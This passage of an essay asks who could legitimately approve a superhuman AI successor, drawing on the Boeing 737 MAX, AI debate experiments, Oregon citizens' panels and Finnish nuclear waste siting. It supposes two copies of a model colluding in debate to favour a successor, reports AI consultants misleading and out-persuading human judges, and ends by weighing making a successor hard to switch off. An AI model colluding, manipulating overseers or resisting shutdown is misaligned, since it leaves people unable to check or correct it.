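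Her criteria are harder to apply to a successor. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, so the advisers who rank highest for expertise often have a conflict of interest. Companies also withhold data, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence, and a layperson would struggle to judge whether they had a good reason.

An AI adviser would be harder still to judge. It can't be ranked by degrees, publications and prizes, and it would rarely make the denier's mistake of repeating itself, since language models are good at producing replies that look like answers. The danger is that it would give a reply like the one about the reptiles, which sounds relevant but is false.

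Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until scientists reach a consensus. Someone reading about AI at home can do that without consequences, but a regulator who suspends judgement on an application makes the company wait. Her advice therefore favours delay while researchers disagree about whether anyone can make a superhuman successor safe. It would favour approval only if trustworthy experts came to agree on the evidence.

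### A regulator that relied on the applicant

In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Its new software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

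*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's own employees do certification work on its behalf. An international panel found that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on these employees, according to the aviation news service AIN (2019). The panel also concluded that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did to properly assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft.

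The FAA's approval of MCAS added little evidence that the system was safe, because the FAA depended on Boeing's account, much like the reviewer who copies the first report. But the public could take certification to mean that both Boeing and the FAA had examined the aircraft.

The MAX is a poor precedent for a regulator approving something it cannot understand, because the faults in MCAS were quite easy to understand. In its own later review, the FAA (2022) listed the system's reliance on a single sensor, its ability to reset and repeat the command, and its authority over the aircraft's trim, which it adjusted by moving a surface on the tail. Any passenger could see the danger of a system that kept pushing the nose down because one sensor was broken.

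According to the House report, the Lion Air aircraft had the same problem the day before it crashed. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the tail control. They landed safely. The captain reported other warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not know what had saved the aircraft.

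Some of the information was missing because people had withheld it. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the committee's five main factors. Other information was available but scattered. The international panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how MCAS grew from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one, and raises the possibility that poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the consequences. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, quote the panel's finding that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". According to the House report, even the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully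 understanding it.

MCAS was therefore opaque to the FAA but not incomprehensible. Fuller disclosure, more specialists and an assessment of the whole aircraft might have prevented the crashes. The same measures would help a regulator assess an opaque successor model. If the successor was incomprehensible, the regulator would still depend on someone else's account of it, even if the company handed over every document it had. The company might depend on one too, if an earlier model had done the design. The MAX is evidence that a dependent regulator can fail even when the facts are simple, so it gives little reason for confidence when they are not.

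The Boeing case also shows the limits of a checklist. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The international panel warned that as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseeable ways, complying with every rule does not necessarily ensure safety. A regulator might easily confirm that a successor had met every written requirement, yet learn little about dangers that nobody anticipated when writing the requirements.

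### Letting AI systems argue with each other

Goldman's novice learns more if she can watch the experts criticise each other. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a version of this for AI, called debate, in which two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. They hoped that a debater would expose a lie the judge would have missed. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

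Results with human judges are mildly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a correct general belief and half with a mistaken one. Debate helped human judges correct their judgements, and less confident judges gained more. Weaker AI models acting as judges did not correct theirs, which is bad news for any plan to have a trusted but weaker model supervise a stronger one.

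Another experiment used a topic on which people already had strong views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. After a debate between two AI systems, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% overall, and by about seven percentage points in each group.

A single AI consultant reduced the accuracy of people with mainstream beliefs from 63.4% to 55.9%. When the consultant argued against what they already believed, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Consultants also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right. If the current model were the nine directors' only adviser, they could likewise become more certain and more often wrong.

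Some earlier experiments had better results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that the AI debaters could read but the judges could not. People got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges got 76% compared with 48%. Debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they had some facts to rely on. Directors could also get such facts if the debaters quoted from test recordings, but quotations from a design they could not understand would not help them.

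*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* recounts that consultancy also did worse than debate in the experiments of 2023 and 2024. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' mistakes came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A more capable adviser is therefore not always better, at least when it might be arguing for the wrong side.

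For a superhuman successor, the most important question is how well debate works as the gap in ability between judge and debaters grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied debate and three other games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the results, debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. None of these experiments involved a superhuman system, because researchers need to know the right answers to grade the judges' decisions.

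The study of the four games also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, but two copies of the current model might not. They could both miss the same flaw, or they could cooperate because both favoured the same successor. Their debate would then be worth no more than a second review that copied the first. Debaters from rival companies would probably be more independent, though those companies would have interests of their own.

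### Advisers who persuade too well

An AI adviser could also persuade the directors even if its advice is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

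The experts then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. They still lost to it, but after coaching they could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. The researchers concluded that the AI's advantage came from producing large amounts of information quickly.

These experiments measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they ended up closer to the truth. An equally skilled but honest AI adviser could help directors reach the right decision sooner, but they could not tell from being persuaded whether their adviser was honest. The COVID-19 results suggest that a capable opponent helps, but a human auditor might not be capable enough. If the auditor had to reply in writing to a model that could produce twenty relevant-sounding facts in a few seconds, the auditor might leave many of them unanswered,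 and the model would then seem to know more by Goldman's test.

The directors could limit how much the model wrote and how fast, and give the auditor a week to check each claim. That would make the contest fairer, but it would also slow down an honest model that had a lot to disclose.

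## Public votes and citizens' panels on technical questions

Voters and local councillors have often had to decide whether to approve technical plans that few of them understood. In several cases researchers recorded what these people knew, whom they relied on and how they voted.

### Five insurance measures on one ballot

In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival measures to reform insurance, mainly car insurance. The measures differed on whether drivers would claim from their own insurer regardless of fault, who would get discounts, how much lawyers could charge and whether insurers could price by neighbourhood. Campaigners spent more than $80 million. About four-fifths of it came from the insurance industry, which passed some of its money through groups that looked as if they spoke for consumers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988), 81% of people polled shortly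 before the vote said television commercials had made the issues more confusing.

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994) used an exit poll to study how voters handled the five insurance measures. He sorted them by how much they knew about the measures' contents and whether they knew the insurance industry's position. Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well informed voters who knew it, differing by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any measure. Voters who knew neither the contents nor the industry's position differed from the well informed by up to 49 points. That largest gap was on Proposition 103, a rate regulation plan backed by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the only one of the five measures to pass, with 51% of the vote.

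These figures slightly overstate the difference between the two groups of poorly informed voters, because Lupia's knowledge test gave people points for some questions they had left blank. Without those points, the largest gap for those who knew the industry's position rises to about 8 points. For those who didn't know it, the largest gap is still about 36 points.

A voter who knew that insurers were paying to defeat a measure could infer that it would cost insurers money and might therefore save her some. She could infer this without liking insurers or believing their commercials, but she had to know who was paying and what they wanted, so it mattered that some of the money was disguised.

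Lupia (2004), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, presents a model of such advice he developed with Mathew McCubbins. An adviser, who may be lying, tells a voter whether a proposal would be better or worse for her than the alternative. If nothing else keeps him honest, she will follow his advice only if she thinks he probably wants the same outcome she does and may know something she doesn't. She can count on choosing well only if she is right about both. A penalty for lying, or a good chance that someone will check what he says, can make up for a lack of shared interests.

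Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by paying participants a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser who might have seen the coin told them "heads" or "tails". The researchers paid some advisers when the participant was right and others when the participant was wrong. Participants had reason to listen to the second kind of adviser only if lying was expensive or someone might correct him. Lupia (1991) showed in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* that without credible sources, even rational voters can choose the outcome they like least, and rich groups can take advantage of this.

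A later exit poll casts doubt on how much a good source helps. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed about a thousand San Diego voters in November 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities get half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. They first asked whether people wanted much more renewable energy even if their bills went up. Later they asked how people had voted and whether they knew that the target was 50%, that the measure set no limit on bills, and that the utilities opposed it. Only 2.4% knew all three.

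As in Lupia's study, people who knew the utilities' position voted much like people who knew the facts. But neither group was more likely than uninformed voters to vote in line with their stated preferences. Lupia could not have found this because he assumed that well-informed voters are better at voting for what they want.

Most of the possible mistakes were votes against the measure. About 36% of those who favoured renewable energy voted against Proposition 7, while 12.5% of those who opposed renewable energy voted for it. Burnett and colleagues suspect that many people vote no when a measure is too complicated to follow. They also concede that Proposition 7 may have been a bad law, in which case some supporters of renewable energy had good reason to reject it. The poll included only one question about preferences, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

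### Oregon's one-page statement

Oregon created the Citizens' Initiative Review to give voters a better source of information on ballot measures than lobby groups. Organisers randomly select 24 residents, balanced across demographic groups, to study a single measure for about a week. The panel questions supporters, opponents and experts, then writes a one-page analysis. The state prints this analysis in the Voters' Pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

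In *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, John Gastil (2014) describes the first review, held in August 2010. The measure would have set longer minimum sentences for certain sex crimes and drunk driving, and nearly three-quarters of Oregonians favoured it. Its supporters brought victims of both crimes to testify. Its opponents then brought crime victims who were against it, and under questioning the evidence for the measure proved weak. By the end, the supporters were telling the panellists that the issue was too complex for them to understand, although they were asking the whole state to vote on it. The panel strongly opposed the measure.

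A company that asked the public to approve a successor AI system would face the same problem if it dismissed a refusal as ignorance, because it is hard to see how the same people would have known enough to approve it.

Gastil and his colleagues then tested how the page affected voters. They randomly assigned 431 Oregonians who had not yet voted or read the pamphlet to four groups. One group read nothing, one read a bland letter from Oregon's Secretary of State, one the official summary and cost estimate, and one the panel's page. About two-thirds of the voters in each of the first three groups supported the measure, compared with 40% of those who read the page. Among people who had been undecided in August, 78% of those who read the page ended up opposed, compared with 47% of the others.

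The measure still passed, with 57% of the vote. People in an experiment read what researchers give them, but voters at home can ignore the pamphlet. In a telephone survey reported in *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018), voters who had used the page also voted differently from those who had not, though some of the survey's results were mixed.

A bad panel could also change people's votes, so a change in votes doesn't show that people voted better. Readers also learned something from the page, which is more encouraging. In a larger test, *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) found that people who read such a page knew more about the policy afterwards, with little sign that they accepted only the facts that suited their side. The gain was larger among people who already had faith in deliberation,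 so those who distrusted the process learned least from the page.

Some of that distrust is reasonable. The Scholars Strategy Network, an American organisation of academics, reported that Oregon's reviews relied on private money. When Massachusetts considered adopting them, people in focus groups wanted to know more about how a review worked before trusting its findings. They would presumably ask even more questions about a panel on AI that an AI company had paid for.

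### A veto in Eurajoki

The Finnish municipality of Eurajoki could stop a nuclear waste project, whereas an Oregon panel can only inform voters. Eurajoki had about 6,000 inhabitants around 2000, and its island of Olkiluoto had had nuclear reactors since the 1970s. According to the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000), the company Posiva applied in May 1999 for a ruling that a permanent store for the country's spent nuclear fuel at Olkiluoto was "in the overall interest of society". To make that ruling, the government needed a statement from the national nuclear safety authority and Eurajoki's consent.

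The council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000, and the government agreed that December. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Stepwise decision making* (2020) reports that Parliament ratified the decision on 18 May 2001. Posiva's *Selecting the Site* gives the parliamentary vote as 159 to 3. Geologists had studied four sites in detail and found them all suitable, so the final choice depended largely on cost and local acceptance.

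The plan was to seal the fuel in copper canisters and bury them deep in the bedrock, and no councillor could have checked that the canisters would last the many thousands of years required. In a presentation on why the municipality accepted the plan, Jalonen (2014) says that people were used to nuclear facilities, had benefited from them and trusted them because they had worked well. Councillors voted on their own opinions rather than their parties', and the Green Party had never existed in Eurajoki. Another presentation, *Local Community Involvement*, mentions jobs, taxes and the "unconditional transparency" of Posiva and the power company TVO.

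About twenty years of running reactors without a serious accident is the sort of track record that Goldman thought a novice should look for. It gave councillors reason to think that the companies were competent and told the truth about problems. But running reactors is different from burying waste, so councillors had to rely on the safety authority to judge the canisters.

The transparency also had limits. The municipality negotiated with the industry in a working party that met 21 times in the two years before the vote, and researchers could not see its minutes until the Supreme Administrative Court ruled on the matter in June 2006. Under the resulting deal, Posiva would lease an old manor house from the municipality and lend the municipality money for a new home for the elderly.

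Critics object that a place so dependent on the nuclear industry was not really free to refuse. Payment alone does not invalidate consent, or nobody could consent to a job. Eurajoki could also have refused without closing its reactors, and Posiva had other sites. But the council might well have hesitated to offend a major employer and taxpayer, and the people who gained most were not always the most worried. In a 2008 postal survey of residents, women and poorer people were more likely to reject the waste. The 20 to 7 vote would have been better evidence that the plan was acceptable if the council had had no financial ties to the industry.

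Experts were less united in Sweden, where the municipality of Östhammar accepted a repository of the same design before the government had formally asked it to decide. In *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, the environmental group MKG criticised the councillors for risking a decision on inadequate evidence. It pointed out that a court and the Swedish Council for Nuclear Waste had both questioned the science behind the copper canisters.

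Councillors cannot settle an argument about copper corrosion, so they should not certify a nuclear waste repository as safe. In Finland, Eurajoki's council decided whether the municipality was willing to have the repository, and the state remained responsible for deciding whether it was safe enough to build. The council's vote allowed Posiva to continue there, but the company spent years excavating and studying the rock before the government let it start construction in 2015.

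### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, want a citizens' assembly to influence how fast frontier AI develops. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already linked the idea to a tradition that includes Swiss open-air assemblies, New England town meetings and Indian village councils. Most of these are open to every local citizen, but a lottery for a worldwide assembly would leave out nearly everyone.

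Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that company heads cannot simply agree to slow down, because American companies fear their rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. They think the situation is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for the hare only if she doubts the others.

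Suppose a share of the stag is worth three hares. A hunter should then stay if she thinks the chance that all the others will stay is more than one in three. If there are five others and each is 80% likely to stay, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or just under 33%, so she should go for the hare, even though every hunter is fairly reliable and would rather have the stag. If each were 90% likely to stay, the chance would be 59% and she should stay.

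The remedy in a stag hunt is therefore assurance, which Landemore and Tang say requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could help with verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' reports will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

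This is a good reason to want a witness with no stake in the race, but only if the race is a stag hunt. A company that would rather be far ahead than share a safe slowdown will keep racing even if it is certain the others have stopped. The members of an assembly could insist on choosing the evaluators, but they would still have to trust them about what was happening inside the companies, because they could not do the evaluations themselves.

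Landemore has long argued that ordinary people are competent to decide such questions as a group. *Democratic Reason* (2013) draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. The best individuals tend to approach a problem similarly and get stuck in the same places, while someone in a varied group can usually find a next step. Landemore infers that a large random sample of citizens, with varied experiences, may decide better than a small elite. Panel members also learn about the subject as they work. The 150 people in France's Citizens' Convention for Climate heard experts over several months and produced 149 proposals, many of which the government and Parliament later weakened or dropped.

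The model assumes that everyone in the group can recognise a better solution once somebody suggests it. This is plausible for many questions about the pace of AI. A nurse might point out that hospitals need a year to test a new system before they depend on it, and the other members could see that she was right. But if no human can follow the design of a successor, the assumption is implausible, because varied experience would not help people recognise a better design. Landemore's answer is therefore much more convincing for the question she wants to put to an assembly than for approving a design.

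Time is another difficulty. Landemore's Noema essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which refers back to her work with Sorota and Tang, says that "if we had a few years", the right approach would be deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly and ideally combined with local referendums. But she writes that there may not be that much time.

### Tang's experience in Taiwan

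In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Kevin Frazier (2026) introduced an October 2026 interview with Tang by noting that demand for AI regulation has surged, but polls show only broadly which proposals people would accept. An assembly can provide more detail because its members can ask for changes to a proposal and explain what they dislike about it.

In 2024, Tang's digital ministry in Taiwan ran a citizens' panel on fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. The ministry sent text messages to people at random and selected about 450 of them to take part. They met online in small groups and supported stricter duties for platforms, such as checking who had paid for an advertisement. Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that year. Participants did not need to understand how deepfakes work to decide that platforms should check who their advertisers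 are. They could also judge the likely results, because they had seen such advertisements themselves.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests other tasks that do not require technical knowledge. An assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do during one. It could also judge whether an institution's past actions were within accepted norms. Campaigners are still working out how to organise such assemblies. The Citizens' Track on AI, which wants to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance, was holding workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

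### Whether everyone else has to defer to the panel

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that giving such panels the power to decide would be undemocratic. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that panel members resemble the rest of the public when they arrive, but then hear evidence, argue and change their minds, as the organisers hope. By the end, their views no longer match those of the public, who missed the discussion but would have to accept the result. Lafont calls this blind deference, because the public can neither check the panel's reasoning nor remove its members.

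Oregon's first review fits Lafont's description. Nearly three-quarters of the public favoured the sentencing measure, but after five days only 3 of the 24 panellists did. A supporter of panels would say that the public would have agreed with the panel if it had known more. Lafont replies that panels usually remain divided, so a citizen who was not there cannot tell which side she would have joined. If she cares most about punishing rapists, for example, she might have sided with the three.

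A small panel can also reach a different decision from the wider public by chance. If 60% of the public would support a proposal after hearing all the evidence, a random panel of 25 people would still have about a 15% chance of a majority against it. With 1,000 members the chance would be practically zero, which is an argument for large assemblies. But a larger assembly would not correct errors caused by misleading evidence that all its members hear.

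Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren defend a more modest role for panels in "Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democratic Systems" (2012). People cannot study every issue, so they have to choose which ones to study and whom to trust on the rest. Parties and lobbies have reasons to mislead them. Members of a randomly chosen panel do not need votes or donations, and they have had time to study the issue, so other citizens can reasonably treat them as trusted proxies. MacKenzie and Warren also think panels can advise governments on new technologies before the wider public has formed a view.

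In 2004, British Columbia set up a citizens' assembly to consider its voting system. The 160 members spent most of a year on this and recommended a form of proportional representation that few people could have explained. In the 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, just short of the 60% it needed. Surveys found that people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote for its proposal. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% voted in favour.

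Trust of this kind is not blind if people can check that the lottery was fair, both sides were heard and nobody paid the members to reach a particular conclusion. The people in Massachusetts wanted those details. Deferring to a panel is also less worrying when citizens keep the final vote, as they did in Oregon and British Columbia, because anyone who distrusts the panel can ignore it. Lafont herself does not object to panels that inform a public debate or help citizens challenge a decision.

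Her objection is much stronger against an assembly whose decision is final, and it is also stronger when the question is about aims. If a panel tells me that a measure will cost $20 million, I need only its honesty. But an honest panel might weigh faster cures against lost jobs quite differently than I would. How fast AI should advance is largely a question about aims. Landemore's preferred plan, which has referendums as well as an assembly, would answer much of the objection, but her faster plan would not.

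### What would still work for a superhuman successor

The shortcut that Californians used would be much less informative. Insurers wanted to keep premiums high and drivers wanted lower ones, so drivers could learn something about their own interests from the insurers' opposition. A company that wants to build a successor has conflicts with the public over profits and power, but neither side would gain from a disaster. If the company spent $100 million on a campaign for approval, voters could infer that it expected to make money, but not much about whether the system was safe, since the company might sincerely believe it was safe and be wrong.

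Voters would learn more from people who spoke against their own interests, such as engineers who gave up valuable shares to oppose the project. An AI adviser could not give them this kind of evidence, because its interests are hard to work out. Lupia and McCubbins's other remedy, checking, would still work for answers that people can verify.

An Oregon-style panel could still question experts on both sides. The 2010 panel could find weaknesses in the evidence because opponents understood it and knew where to attack it. Human critics could do the same with a company's test results, its shutdown plans and its account of who would control the system. If the dispute were about the design itself, no human critics would understand it well enough to do this, however long the hearings lasted.

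Eurajoki's veto would be easy to copy, but it might be less useful. A town that refuses a repository no longer has to deal with it, and the company can go to another suitable site. If a country refuses a successor, however, a company may build it in another country, and the people who refused may still have to live with the consequences. Their veto would protect them only if other countries had one and used it, or had agreed to respect theirs. People would also lack the trust that Eurajoki developed over two decades of living with reactors, at least for a first superhuman model. But a ratifier funded by a legislature could depend less on the company's money than Eurajoki did.

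An assembly could still decide how much risk people should accept for a given benefit, or how long to wait when the experts are unsure. It could publish its reasons on a single page for others to read and dispute. But if its main reason for approving a new model was that an earlier model had found the design safe, readers would have no way to check that reason from the page.

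## Approval that binds others and cannot be withdrawn

Suppose a country holds a referendum on whether a company may build a superhuman successor. Voters hear honest evidence from both sides, learn everything that anyone knows about the risks, and approve the plan by 70% to 30%. Their approval might still not make the decision legitimate, because people in every other country and people born long afterwards will also have to live with the result, and perhaps nobody will be able to reverse it if the plan goes wrong.

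### Who gets a say

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from an enormous gun. The weather improves in some countries and gets worse in others. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) uses the story to introduce the principle that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. On this principle, American voters could not authorise the gun by themselves, even if they all supported it.

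In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin defended a very broad version, in which everyone whom a decision might possibly affect should have a vote. For many decisions, that means nearly everyone in the world. A narrower rule would give a vote only to the people a decision actually affects, but who they are can depend on the result. Suppose a town votes on a new airport. Villagers under the flight path will have to put up with the noise only if the town votes yes, so the town cannot tell whether they were entitled to vote until it has counted the votes.

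The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best anyone would find for deciding whom to include, but he worried about where it led. Fung and Gray recount that a friend from Latin America told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's version is the only coherent one, but that it cannot do the principle's original job of drawing boundaries between electorates. That is a serious problem for deciding who may vote on an airport, but it matters less for a superhuman successor, because that decision could affect everyone and so no boundary is needed.

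*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* raises another objection, that arguments of this kind do not specify what is wrong with being affected. A baker who opens a shop opposite another baker's and takes half her customers affects her badly without wronging her. Someone who loses a job to a successor may also be badly affected without being wronged. But a successor that killed people or took control of their government would wrong them on almost any view. The risk of those outcomes gives outsiders a better claim to a say than the effect on their wages does.

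Lazar makes a related point about consent to digital platforms. When someone shares her data with a company, the company can draw conclusions about people who never agreed to share theirs. Lazar doubts that such consent has much moral force, because nobody has the authority to accept its burdens on other people's behalf. Just as a patient cannot accept a risk for everyone else on her ward, the 70% who voted for the successor cannot accept one for people abroad, however well they understand it.

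### Risks that people may impose on each other

Every driver slightly raises the chance that someone else will die, but nobody asks the whole town for permission before driving to work. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if everyone had to consent to every risk, we would have "a society of stalemates", in which you could stop me from driving and I could stop you from heating your house with coal.

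Risk analysts usually avoid the stalemate by adding up everyone's benefits and risks. To illustrate what can go wrong, Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who would each have a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman causes 0.9 deaths on average, and releasing the gas causes 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because the totals don't reflect the unfairness to the one person who would bear nearly all the risk.

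Hansson prefers to start from a right not to be put at risk by others, and to ask what could override it. A benefit to somebody else is not enough, since a company could then endanger its neighbours to enrich its customers. Requiring a benefit to the person at risk is too strict, because a stranger's driving puts me at risk without benefiting me. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. You may drive near me if I may drive near you, and the factory that makes your medicine may put me at risk if the one that makes my paint puts you at risk. But such an exchange could be unfair, leaving miners only slightly better off than they would be outside society while office workers live in comfort. Hansson's final rule is that people may impose a risk on someone only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

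This rule does not require anyone's vote, so it gives a company another way to reject premise 1. To use it, the company would have to show a farmer in Peru who has never used AI that she would get a fair share of the new medicines and wealth, and that these benefits were worth the risk to her. The company could not defend the risk as a trade like the one drivers make with each other, because she has no comparable risk to impose on the company.

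The size of the risk is also a problem. Hansson observes that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. He also notes that the usual argument for maximising average benefits relies on good and bad luck evening out over many decisions, which cannot happen when an outcome is as extreme as a nuclear war. A successor that wrote better tax software could probably satisfy his rule, but a superhuman one could do so only if its owner shared the gains very widely and had much better evidence about the risk than anyone has now.

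### People not yet born

Goodin's reasoning also applies to future people, because a superhuman successor might well affect them, but they cannot vote. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. Such a commissioner can object on their behalf and may do it well, but future people cannot choose or dismiss her.

People born after the approval could complain that nobody had left them any say in how they were governed, but it is unclear whether they could complain that it had made them worse off. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. A woman born in 2150 in a world transformed by a successor would probably not have existed without it, so she could not make that second complaint. Being left no say could still wrong her, just as an owner wrongs a child born to enslaved parents, even though the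 child might never have existed if her parents had been free.

Present voters cannot get the approval of future voters, but they can leave them able to decide differently. Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument in a 1789 letter to James Madison, writing that the earth belongs to the living and proposing that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that this would cause constant upheaval, and that people who do not object to an old law can count as accepting it. His reply is sensible for laws that people can repeal, but if they could not repeal a law, their silence would not show whether they accepted it.

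Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, relies on the same difference. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to block superintelligence for now. He argues that humanity as a whole should make such an irreversible decision, and that people who wait can still go ahead later if they have strong safety guarantees. Waiting also does permanent harm, because patients who die during the delay cannot benefit from a later approval. But the survivors can still change the policy, which they might not be able to do after a bad approval.

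### Selling oneself into slavery

People often give valid consent to things they cannot undo, such as donating a kidney. The donor can still make all her other decisions. Philosophers have worried more about agreements in which people give up their power to make decisions.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery.

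1. We let a man make his own choices out of regard for his liberty.
2. His choices are evidence that what he chooses is good for him, or at least bearable.
3. By selling himself, he gives up all future use of his liberty.
4. Once he is a slave, his staying is no longer evidence that slavery suits him, because he cannot leave.

Mill concluded that a regard for liberty cannot require us to uphold the sale.

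The first step carries over easily to a community, whose equivalent of liberty is self-government. The second and fourth steps do too. When voters keep a government in office, that is some evidence that they can bear it, but only if they could have removed it. Approval they can't withdraw shows only what they wanted on the day of the vote.

The third step applies here only in extreme cases. Mill accepted that people constantly have to agree to limits on their freedom. A country that lets a successor run its railways gives up very little if it can take them back. It would be in the slave's position only if it also gave up the power to take back the decisions it had handed over.

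Some philosophers reject Mill's conclusion even for individuals. Robert Nozick thought that a free society would let people sell themselves, and a father might have an excellent reason to do it, such as paying for treatment that would save his daughter's life. But he would be giving up only his own freedom, whereas the 70% in a referendum would also bind the other 30%.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people cannot hand itself over to a king. To do so, he reasoned, it would have to either give itself away or sell itself. Only a nation of madmen would give itself away, and madness creates no rights. A sale requires a price, but a slave cannot hold his master to a price, because the master owns whatever the slave receives. Even if adults could sell themselves, they could not sell their children, because the children's freedom belongs to the children.

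The first part of this argument is too hasty, since sane people join strict monasteries. The point about what people get in return is better, and it applies to promises that a successor's owner will share its wealth with everyone. Such a promise is valuable while courts can enforce it, but an owner who became too powerful for any court could stop sharing at will. Rousseau's point about children is the hardest to answer. Parents commit their children to many things, such as a language and a nationality, but the children can usually change these when they grow up.

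Neither philosopher's argument rules out delegation. Rousseau thought a people could appoint a government to carry out its laws, as long as it could dismiss that government.

### Ropes and constitutions

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him however much he begs. Giving up the power to decide for an hour probably saves his life. Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher, compared constitutions to Ulysses' ropes in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish the principles of human dignity and democracy, however large the majority in favour.

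A supporter of handing decisions to a successor could make the same comparison. If hospitals depended on the successor, voters might switch it off in a panic after one frightening news story, and many patients would die. A careful community might decide in advance to make it difficult to switch off.

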